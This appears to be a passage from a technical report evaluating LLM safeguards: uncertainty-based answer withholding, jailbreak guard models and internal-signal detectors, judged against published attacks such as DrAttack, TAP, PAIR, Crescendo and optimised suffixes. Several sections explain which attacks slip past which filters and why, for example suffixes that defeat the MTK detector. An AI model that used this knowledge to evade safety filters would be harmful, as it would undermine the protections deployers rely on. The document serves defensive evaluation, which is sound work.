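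Withholding 200 answers at random would remove about 40 errors and leave the error rate at 20%. A perfect uncertainty score would remove all 200 errors. The filter cut the error rate by 7.5 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 0.375 of the available gain. Kang and colleagues report the prediction-rejection ratio, which makes this comparison over all possible thresholds. A ratio of 0 is as good as random withholding, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence had a ratio of 0.740 on trivia but only 0.369 on maths.

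A weak generator makes the trade-off much worse. On NQ-Open, Bouchard and Chauhan's best agreement score raised accuracy from 28% to 51% at the threshold with the highest F1 and kept 64% of the correct answers. For 1,000 questions, that means showing about 350 answers, almost half of them wrong, and withholding about 650, of which about 100 were right. A stricter threshold raised accuracy to 63%, which is still too low for a bank.

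The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong fee costs the bank $20 in refunds and complaints, and a withheld answer costs $5 because the customer phones staff instead. In the example with 1,000 answers, withholding 200 costs $1,000 and avoids 100 errors worth $2,000, so the filter saves the bank $1,000. If a wrong fee cost only $8, the avoided errors would be worth $800 and the filter would lose the bank $200. At the original costs, the bank should withhold an answer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25% ($5/$20).

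However, a UQLM score of 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean a 25% chance of error, so the developer first has to calibrate the scores on a graded sample of the assistant's answers. UQLM's tutorials include one on calibration, and the developer could use the same sample for conformal prediction. The bank should repeat the calibration when its fees change. As Kang and colleagues note, an uncertainty score reflects what the model learned in training, so an assistant that learned last year's fee can keep giving it with high confidence.

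Bouchard and Chauhan suggest sending low-scoring answers to a person, which is an alternative to withholding them. In the bank example, a reviewer who checked the 200 lowest-scoring answers would find 100 errors, compared with about 40 in a random 200. Reviewing answers before they go out is too slow for live chat but could work for emails. A later review would still show the bank which questions its assistant gets wrong.

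UQLM can also change the answer the user sees. One setting groups the assistant's answers by meaning and replaces the original with the most common answer in the largest group. If the assistant first answers 23.99% but most of its other answers are 3%, the customer gets 3%. It can also replace a correct answer with a false one when the majority is wrong.

For long answers, UQLM can remove individual claims instead of withholding the whole text. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the documentation for version 0.6.8, the package splits an answer into claims, checks each against several other answers to the same question, drops those that score below the threshold and rebuilds the text from the rest. In the documentation's example, a claim about a person's date of birth scores 0.95 and stays in. The documentation rates the added delay as high to very high, the longest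 of any family of methods in the package.

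## Jailbreak filters tested on published and unseen attacks

A correct answer to a dangerous question can get a high confidence score, so an uncertainty score doesn't stop a bank's customer from getting forbidden material from its assistant. Jailbreak filters are meant to do that, and many of them are guard models like IBM's Granite Guardian. The best of them detect about nine in ten published attacks. But a leading guard model gave the expected verdict on only a third of 145 prompts written for one study, though the choice of prompts accounts for part of that result.

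### How a guard model learns and reaches a verdict

Developers usually start with a general language model and train it further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. For each example, the training program calculates a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes change the model most. The model learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be what the developer intended. If most of the examples that mention bombs are unsafe, the model may also label a history student's question about bombs unsafe.

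*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models from Meta that detect different things because their labels differ. Meta built the first Llama Guard on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and trained it on examples sorted by type of harm, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm, so it mainly detects harmful subjects. It classifies prompts and answers as separate tasks, and developers can adapt it to other policies. Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters, and Meta trained it on a large collection of attacks. It detects manipulation by giving each text a probability for each of three labels, "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak".

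The developer still has to turn Prompt Guard's three probabilities into a decision to block or allow the prompt. Suppose a prompt gets 0.005 for benign, 0.600 for injection and 0.395 for jailbreak. A filter that blocks prompts with a jailbreak probability above 0.5 allows this one. A filter that adds the two attack probabilities gets 0.995 and blocks it, even with a threshold of 0.99.

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict. ARBITER, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, introduced in July, works like this:

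1. The model writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmless.
2. It separately writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmful.
3. It compares the two and names a winner, which can only be "safe" or "unsafe".
4. It outputs the final label and, for an unsafe prompt, the words that led to the verdict.

Such a model is hard to train with the usual method, which averages the loss over every token. If an example has 300 tokens of reasoning, 20 of formatting and one for the label, the label makes up only 1/321 of the average. Islam and colleagues instead average the loss within each part of the output, then add the averages using chosen weights. A version with no reasoning had an F1 of 83.9 out of 100 on test prompts from its own training collection. Adding the two-sided reasoning with the usual loss lowered F1 to 77.8, and changing the loss raised it to 87.1.

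Writing out the reasoning also takes time. The same researchers, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), address this in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their new model, LR-GUARD, replaces the written reasoning with 32 trained placeholder tokens that it processes in one pass. It runs 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts and had the higher F1 in six of nine comparisons, mostly by a point or less. A second component can write out the reasoning afterwards for anyone inspecting a decision, but this text is a reconstruction and played no part in the verdict.

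### Six filters before and after the generator

Xin and colleagues objected that researchers usually test jailbreaks on a language model alone, although deployed models tend to have filters. They merged five public collections, removed prompts with overlapping meanings and kept 417 harmful requests. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

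The researchers ran ten published attack methods against seven generators: five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer. Six filters scored the prompts, and five of them also scored the answers:

- OpenAI's moderation service
- Llama Guard, apparently the 8-billion-parameter model from its third generation
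- Prompt Guard
- InjecGuard, a small model trained not to rely on words that merely resemble an attack
- o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI that received each text and the question of whether it described harmful behaviour
- GradSafe, which uses a language model's internal signals and can check only prompts

The pass rate is the share of attacks that a filter flags neither in the prompt nor in the answer. Some published figures can't be right, because the pass rate is higher than the share of prompts that the filter missed. The two attacks in the table below have consistent figures for all six filters. DrAttack breaks a request into parts, and TAP uses a second language model to refine the prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, DrAttack succeeded 67% of the time against Mistral-7B, and TAP succeeded 41% of the time against GPT-4o.

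| Filter | DrAttack on Mistral-7B: prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate | TAP on GPT-4o: prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 70% | 35% | 29% | 64% | 9% | 35% |
| Llama Guard | 58% | 31% | 26% | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 50% | 38% | 38% | 24% | 19% | 63% |
| GradSafe | 9% | – | 91% | 79% | – | 21% |
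| o3 | 98% | 83% | 2% | 97% | 58% | 2% |

Checking the answers as well as the prompts added little for OpenAI's moderation service, which missed 30% of the DrAttack attacks at the input and 29% after both checks. It helped Llama Guard more, reducing the undetected share from 42% to 26%. Any combination of filters is less useful when its checks miss the same cases.

Xin and colleagues also ran the filters on the 417 harmful requests without jailbreaks and on the 417 harmless requests paired with them.

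| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged | Time per sample, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.455 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.028 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.219 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 s (input only) |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 s |

The paper's table gives the times in seconds, as here, but its text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds must be right for o3, because a reasoning model on a remote server can't return a verdict in seven milliseconds. If the same unit applies to the other filters, GradSafe would make a customer wait 40 seconds. The o3 filter cost $0.0096 per sample, or $960 per 100,000.

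### Were the filters effective?

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier work may have overestimated the threat from jailbreaks. The results support part of this, but Prompt Guard's figures do not. It flagged nearly every attack prompt but also every harmless one, so it did no better than a filter that blocks every message. The researchers criticise its false alarms but still cite it, along with o3, as evidence that filters can stop most attacks at the input.

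"At least one filter" is also a generous standard, since a developer has to choose a filter before the attack arrives. Running all of them and blocking whatever any of them flags would catch the most attacks, but it would also combine their false alarms. Without Prompt Guard, the other five would block between 14% of the harmless partners, if o3 made every mistake the others made, and 43%, if their mistakes never overlapped.

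The best evidence for the conclusion comes from o3, which let through 2% of the attacks in the table. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, but these were deliberately close to forbidden subjects, and questions about credit-card fees should cause far fewer false alarms. The delay is a more serious objection to using o3 in a live chat.

Llama Guard is fast and flagged only 6% of the harmless partners. It detected 96% of plain harmful requests but only about 60% of the DrAttack and TAP prompts. Wording that makes a generator answer a dangerous request can therefore also hide the request from a guard model, even if nobody designed the wording to do that.

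The pass rate can also overstate the danger, because it includes prompts that got through the filter but that the generator then refused. When TAP attacked GPT-4o, 28% of the attempts got past Llama Guard and 41% succeeded against the generator without a filter. The share that did both could be anything from 0% to 28%. Xin and colleagues define a stricter measure that requires an attack to do both, but their main tables don't report it. The tables compare pass rates with success rates instead, so they give little indication of how much harm the filters prevented.

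The output checks look weaker when compared with GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 jud‌ged that Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, succeeded against GPT-4o in 43% of attempts. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the prompts but only 11% of the answers, so it missed at least 32 of every 43 answers that GPT-4 counted as successes, or about three-quarters. GPT-4 may have counted some harmless answers, but the gap between 43% and 11% is large.

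Finally, the attacks in this experiment targeted the generators, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that most weren't designed to get past a separate filter. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing what the filter blocks, would probably do better.

### Prompt Guard's false alarms: 100% or 0.6%

A later test of Prompt Guard produced a very different result. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured a false-positive rate of 0.6% on 1,000 harmless prompts, or six flagged prompts. The two papers share an author, Michael Backes, but neither explains the difference. The tests may have used different versions of Prompt Guard, different prompts or different thresholds.

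The version is probably not the reason, because both papers cite the same release, Prompt-Guard-86M.

The two studies used different harmless prompts. Chang and colleagues had ChatGPT generate legal and harmless instructions, such as a request for a short email to a professor about a late assignment. They included some harmless role-play because ordinary users often role-play with no bad intent. Xin and colleagues' harmless prompts were about bombs, suicide and hacking. Those topics could account for some extra false alarms, but Prompt Guard looks for signs of manipulation rather than dangerous subjects, so a sensitive topic alone seems unlikely to explain why it flagged all 417.

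The attack results also suggest that the two experiments differed in more than their harmless prompts. Both groups tested PAIR, another attack that uses a second language model, with prompts aimed at the generator Vicuna-7B. Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the PAIR prompts in the earlier experiment and 33% in the later one. For TAP, it flagged 100% and 33%. The groups started from different harmful requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences of over 60 points. The filter seems to have run at two very different operating points.

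The threshold alone can't explain this, since Xin and colleagues used 0.99, and a high threshold should reduce false alarms. But they applied it to the sum of the "injection" and "jailbreak" probabilities. Ordinary user requests are instructions, just as prompt injections are, so the injection label may fit almost any normal prompt. Chang and colleagues ran Prompt Guard at its default settings and don't say how those settings combine the labels. If the defaults ignore the injection label for user messages, or require one attack label to be the most probable, they would flag far fewer prompts.

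The summed score is the most likely explanation for the gap between 100% and 0.6%, though neither group tested it. A developer could check in an afternoon by running the same harmless prompts with and without the injection label. Until someone does, neither figure is dependable for Prompt Guard. At the settings that produced the 0.6% figure, the filter also gave much weaker protection, detecting only 53% to 59% of the attack prompts.

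### Ten guard models on 145 new prompts

All the attacks that Xin and colleagues used were already public, so the makers of a guard model could have trained it on them, on purpose or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested for this by adding unpublished prompts. Of its 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Young considered 135 of the new prompts harmful and 10 harmless. He ran each prompt once through each of ten guard models, and a program sorted the outputs into "refuse", "allow" or unreadable.

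Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. But its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 percentage points. Young recommends judging guard models by how well they generalise rather than by overall accuracy. On that measure, he ranks IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B best, with a gap of 6.5 points.

These gaps partly reflect the number of harmless prompts in each set, about 500 in the public set and only 10 in the new one. Most guard models usually classify harmless prompts correctly, which raises their public scores. (Young's listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but his results fit a total of 1,445, with 500 harmless prompts in the public set.) The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model detected, calculated from Young's overall figures. It shows ranges because he doesn't report each model's results on the 10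 new harmless prompts.

| Guard model | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
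| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 18–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and large for the three strongest models, but it disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which detected about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Young reports a gap of 26.2 points for this model, but nearly all of it comes from the 500 easy harmless prompts.

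The size of the gap is therefore a poor way to choose a guard model. A model that guessed at random would have no gap, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was close to that. It caught about half the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. Even after its large drop, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and made far fewer mistakes on harmless ones.

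Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B failed on half the harmful prompts but explicitly allowed only 12.5% of them. For more than a third, the program apparently couldn't read a verdict in the model's output. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of responses. Young calls this a new kind of jailbreak that turns the guard model into a source of harmful text. That text is a danger only if an application shows it to users, which most have no reason to do. The more common risk is that the application treats an unreadable reply as a pass, the fault that NVIDIA fixed in NeMo Guardrails.

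Young also reports that smaller models did better within two families. LlamaGuard-3-1B had an overall accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one only 3%, so the two were making different trade-offs between missed attacks and false alarms. On two moderation benchmarks in Islam and colleagues' comparison, the larger model had F1 scores of about 77, against 50 and 47 for the smaller. Young's results are therefore not a good reason to choose the smaller model.

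### Contamination or harder prompts?

Young suggests that the drop on new prompts may come from training-data contamination. If a guard model's training data included the public test prompts, its score on them would partly measure memorization. He says his experiment can't prove that contamination caused the drop.

Contamination is plausible. One of Young's public collections dates from 2024, and another contains jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023, so a guard model released in 2025 could easily have trained on both. Contamination would also fit the results in the table, where the model with the best score on public attacks had the largest drop on unseen ones. But Young didn't examine any model's training data.

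The new prompts are also less openly harmful than many of the public ones. Most are phrased as questions from businesses or researchers and avoid alarming words. Guard models did worst on the 28 prompts with a business framing, where 96.8% of verdicts were wrong and even the best model detected only a quarter of the prompts. A model could therefore do worse on the new prompts even if it had never been trained on the public ones.

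Some of the labels are also doubtful. Young's examples of "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety information. Another group includes a shopper who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Young's error rates imply that a guard model should have refused such prompts. A shop might want to detect pressure on its refund policy, but a guard model trained on violence and self-harm would not be expected to flag it. Young reports that two annotators agreed closely on the labels for these prompts, but they may have applied a standard that the guard models were not trained on.

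Doubtful labels in those two groups can't account for the whole drop. Leaving out all 20 of their prompts would raise Qwen3Guard's detection of new harmful prompts to 43% at most, still less than half its rate on public ones. Some of the business and research prompts are also ambiguous, including one about how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign, so the true detection rate could be higher. Young wrote the new prompts himself and concedes that he may have favoured the kinds of attack he expected to succeed.

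ARBITER gives a rough idea of how much performance can drop without contamination, because separate versions were trained on three known collections. On prompts from another collection, each version's F1 was 5 to 16 points lower than that of the version trained on that collection, so a change of source is enough to cause a clear drop. Qwen3Guard's drop was far larger, but it was measured in accuracy rather than F1, and Young's prompts were probably further from anything in its training data.

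Young also tried seven instruction templates for presenting the prompts to the guard models, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point. He takes this as a sign that it learned general ideas about safety, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that it overfitted to public benchmarks. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, because the user prompts were the same under every template and a model that had memorised them would be just as stable.

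A better experiment would keep the difficulty constant by pairing each public prompt with a new version that has the same intent and uses the same type of attack. If a guard model did much worse on the new versions, the likely reason would be that it had memorized the public ones.

Mislabelled prompts in the public collections offer another test. Chang and colleagues found that a well-known collection of shared jailbreaks, apparently the one Young used, contains two prompts that don't look like attacks, one for a coding tutor and one for a travel itinerary. If a guard model flagged this coding tutor prompt but passed a newly written one, it would probably have learned the label from the collection.

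Harder and more ambiguous prompts probably explain a good part of the gap, and contamination may explain some of the rest. Either way, Qwen3Guard's 91% score on public prompts didn't predict how it would do on unfamiliar ones, so a bank choosing a filter should write its own test prompts and keep them private. It would need more than 145 prompts to compare models with similar scores, since Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points for a set of that size.

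### Newer guard models and filters that keep learning

Tests from 2026 cover newer guard models but mostly use familiar attacks. Chang and colleagues ran more than 1,400 jailbreaks from over ten published methods or collections against three old language models. When ChatGLM3-6B was the target, Llama Guard 4 flagged the prompt or the answer in 72% of attacks, and OpenAI's moderation service did so in 40%. On 1,000 harmless prompts, the false-positive rate was 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's service.

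Detection rates varied widely around the average, depending on the attack. Prompt Guard flagged every prompt from two well-known role-play templates and none from two other families. Llama Guard 4 flagged 49% and 65% of the prompts from the role-play templates and at least 97% from each of the other two families. This is roughly what their training would suggest, since the templates are classic examples of manipulation. These differences are a good reason to test filters by attack type.

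In Islam and colleagues' comparison, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had an F1 of only 8.5 on AEGIS2.0, a benchmark for harmful prompts in general, while Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3. A harmful request in plain language contains no manipulation to detect, so this score is a poor measure of how well Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues' own system, GuardrailAgent, is designed to handle unseen attacks by continuing to learn after release. It stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 papers about attacks, and about 900 answers produced by jailbreaks. The first stage compares a new prompt with the stored prompts. If none is close enough, a language model checks the new prompt against the summaries. The second stage compares the generator's answer with the stored answers. When it catches an attack that the first stage missed, the system adds the prompt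 to its collection.

With its collection filled in advance, GuardrailAgent detected 94% of the attacks on ChatGLM3-6B and flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts. The false alarms came partly from those mislabelled entries. For example, a request for a simple debugging exercise resembled the stored coding tutor entry.

GuardrailAgent's lead over Llama Guard 4 depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, in 100,000 prompts GuardrailAgent would catch 94 of the 100 jailbreaks and block about 1,600 harmless messages. Llama Guard 4 would catch 72 and block about 100 harmless messages. A bank might reasonably prefer Llama Guard 4's result, although the figure of 100 is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm in the test. GuardrailAgent also takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 to check the answer.

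This was also largely a test on known attacks. The role-play templates that GuardrailAgent detected every time come from the same published work that supplied many of its stored prompts. It detected only 70% to 77% of the prompts from PAIR, which produces more varied wording, depending on the target. When Chang and colleagues reworded the jailbreaks to make them less similar to the stored ones, only 3.3% got past the input stage, compared with 6.9% of the originals. The rewording seems to have weakened the attacks as well as disguising them.

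In the fairest test of learning, GuardrailAgent started with an empty collection. Its input stage detected about 3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing about 90 of them. It learned quickly when an attack reused a template and slowly on PAIR and TAP. But it can learn only from attacks that its output stage catches, and on a harder set of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the output stage caught only 15.9% of those that got past the input stage.

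## Perplexity and internal-signal detectors under a fixed false-alarm limit

Some jailbreak filters use numbers that a language model produces as it processes a prompt, such as token probabilities or the hidden states in its layers, so they need no guard model. Some of their developers report AUROCs above 0.9. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested them more strictly, using thresholds meant to flag only 1% of real users' harmless prompts. At those thresholds, none of the four detectors that use a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of published attacks on average.

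### Perplexity, whole and in windows

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the standard formula for perplexity, or how improbable a language model finds a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where each p is the probability of a token given everything before it. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

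Because the formula averages over the whole text, a short burst of gibberish can be hard to detect in a longer prompt. Suppose a prompt has 16 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, and four near-random ones, each with a probability of 0.001. The negative logarithms add up to 16 × 1.39 + 4 × 6.91, or about 49.8. Dividing by 20 gives 2.49, so the perplexity is about 12. A filter that scores only the four near-random tokens gets a perplexity of 1,000.

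A windowed filter therefore splits the prompt into short stretches and flags it if any stretch is too improbable. A window of ten tokens that contains all four strange ones has a perplexity of about 36, which is easier to detect than 12 but far below 1,000. With a very short window, a rare surname or a reference number in a bank customer's message can also look improbable.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023, soon after the first automated attacks that add an optimised string of characters, mostly gibberish, to a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that checked the whole prompt and one that checked ten-token windows. Across five models, each filter caught at least 99% of the attacks.

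Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their collection, which put no limit on false alarms. On ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on which model calculated the probabilities. They rounded the false-alarm rate to one prompt in ten and called it untenable for a filter that discards what it flags, but thought perplexity could still be useful for choosing prompts for a second check. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that Alon and Kamfonas also found in 2023 that perplexity alone could cause many false alarms.

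These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because many later attacks use readable text. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter on retrieved emails worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. Some products still include perplexity rules, and NeMo Guardrails has two.

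### Four ways to read the generator's internal signals

A fluent jailbreak can look like ordinary text and still affect the model in an unusual way. Internal-signal detectors look for such effects inside the model. They don't work with most commercial models because the providers hide these signals.

The simplest internal-signal detector is a linear probe like the one that estimated semantic entropy, but trained to detect harmful prompts. The developer records the hidden state at one layer for prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then fits a logistic regression to them. The regression learns one weight for each number in the hidden state (4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model). To score a new prompt, the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes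 about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier.

A probe can also work on a model other than the one it was trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from each one. On prompts from datasets not used for training, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. A developer who upgrades a model may therefore be able to keep the probe, but would still have to check the old threshold on the new model, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

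In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair a prompt with the answer "Sure" and calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its loss on that pair. They had noticed that unsafe prompts produce similar gradients in certain parts of the model, while safe prompts produce different ones. Two safe and two unsafe reference prompts are enough to find those parts and store a typical unsafe pattern. GradSafe then scores a new prompt by how closely its gradients match that pattern. Calculating gradients takes more computation than just running the model, and GradSafe took about 40 seconds per prompt in Xin and colleagues' experiment.

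*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks for signs that the model is inclined to refuse. It uses a list of words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". At each layer, it converts the hidden state at the prompt's last token into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary and measures how strongly those scores favour the refusal words. It then adds up the results over the layers that best separate a few safe and unsafe examples. Jiang and colleagues designed it for models that process images as well as text.

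The most elaborate of the four is MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe a detector that follows a prompt through all the layers:

1. The developer stores the hidden states of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer. None of them has to be a jailbreak.
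2. For a new prompt, MTK sorts all 1,600 references at each layer from nearest to farthest. It finds the ten nearest harmless ones and averages their positions in the list.
3. If the ten nearest references are all harmless, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If three harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, the harmless ones occupy positions 4 to 13 and the average is 8.5.
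4. The averages from all the layers form a sequence. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, learns what the sequences of harmless prompts look like and gives unusual sequences a high score.

Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to be near harmful references in some layers and to move towards harmless ones in later layers, where the model determines its response. They report an average AUROC of 0.94 across four models and ten kinds of attack.

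### Setting the threshold on real traffic

Tehabsim's group tested all four detectors and a windowed perplexity filter on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, which are open chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks came from the collection released with MTK and belonged to twelve published families. The group trained the linear probe on the same 1,600 reference prompts that MTK uses.

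To limit false alarms to 5%, a developer scores a sample of harmless prompts and chooses the threshold that 5% of them exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold so that ten of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, exceeded it. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users. The table gives the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

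| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could push a true 5% false-alarm rate up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 figures are higher. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the rate was over 5% in 19 of 20 cases.

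MTK and the linear probe exceeded the limit partly because 300 of their harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. These detectors therefore rated the other Dolly prompts as especially harmless, and the low scores pulled their thresholds down. GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use those references and also exceeded the limit, so this can't be the whole explanation. The small sample size doesn't explain it either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat than when they used Dolly.

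A similar overlap may make one of MTK's published results look better than it should. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They took those prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that also supplied 200 of MTK's harmless references.

The remedy is to set the threshold using messages like those the filter will handle. Tehabsim and colleagues reset it using about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested the result on 500 others. MTK's false-positive rate was then between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it caught fewer attacks, because its earlier performance had depended partly on a threshold that would have blocked far too many real users. Its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

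The nanoGCG attacks, which use an automatically optimised suffix, show the effect clearly. MTK caught 39 of the 42 attacks on Llama-2 with the Dolly threshold and 18 with the ToxicChat threshold, although its scores for the prompts were the same both times. On the other three models, it still caught 88% to 95% of the nanoGCG attacks with the ToxicChat threshold, close to the 93% that Zhang and colleagues report for a version of the same attack. The main evaluation by Zhang and colleagues also included ToxicChat prompts, but their released software doesn't contain the procedure for setting the threshold, so Tehabsim's group couldn't reproduce it exactly.

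Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. Neither collection resembles the messages a bank receives, so a bank should set its threshold on a sample of its own messages. It should first remove any attacks from the sample, because their high scores would raise the threshold and let similar attacks through.

A stricter limit needs a larger sample. With 1,000 messages, a 1% limit leaves ten above the threshold, but a 0.1% limit leaves only one. A single odd message could then move the threshold a long way. This matters in practice because the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* run at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

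Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, had the same difficulty with two probes on Vicuna. They set the thresholds to block 1% of a set of general instructions. The probe that reads a middle layer then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, even though its AUROC there was 0.933. Those prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so questions about card fees should cause fewer false alarms. The probe that reads an early layer is more worrying, because it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643 but separated two harmless collections from each other with an AUROC of 0.866. A probe can apparently learn the style of a collection more easily than harm, which would help explain why a threshold set on one collection fails on another.

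### How an AUROC of 0.918 can go with 0.2% detection

On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, a family of attacks that attach a suffix to a harmful request. At the 5% setting, it caught one of 500 SAA prompts.

Both figures can be right because, when few false alarms are allowed, a filter catches an attack only if the attack scores higher than nearly all the harmless prompts. Suppose there are 100 harmless prompts, and every attack scores between the eighth- and ninth-highest of them. Each attack outscores 92 of the 100, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the developer can accept only five false alarms, the threshold has to sit between the fifth- and sixth-highest harmless scores, which is above every attack, so the filter catches none. With a limit of eight false alarms, it could catch them all.

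Something close to this happened on Llama-2, where MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The SAA scores are bunched just under the threshold. If attack and harmless scores had instead followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.918 would mean a detection rate of about 63% at the 5% limit. Readers who take a high AUROC as a sign of good protection are probably assuming something like that.

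The released SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, which could have caused the bunching. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore made a new set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, so on those two models MTK can detect the harmful requests but the suffixes prevent it from doing so. On Vicuna it caught only 6.7% even without the suffixes.

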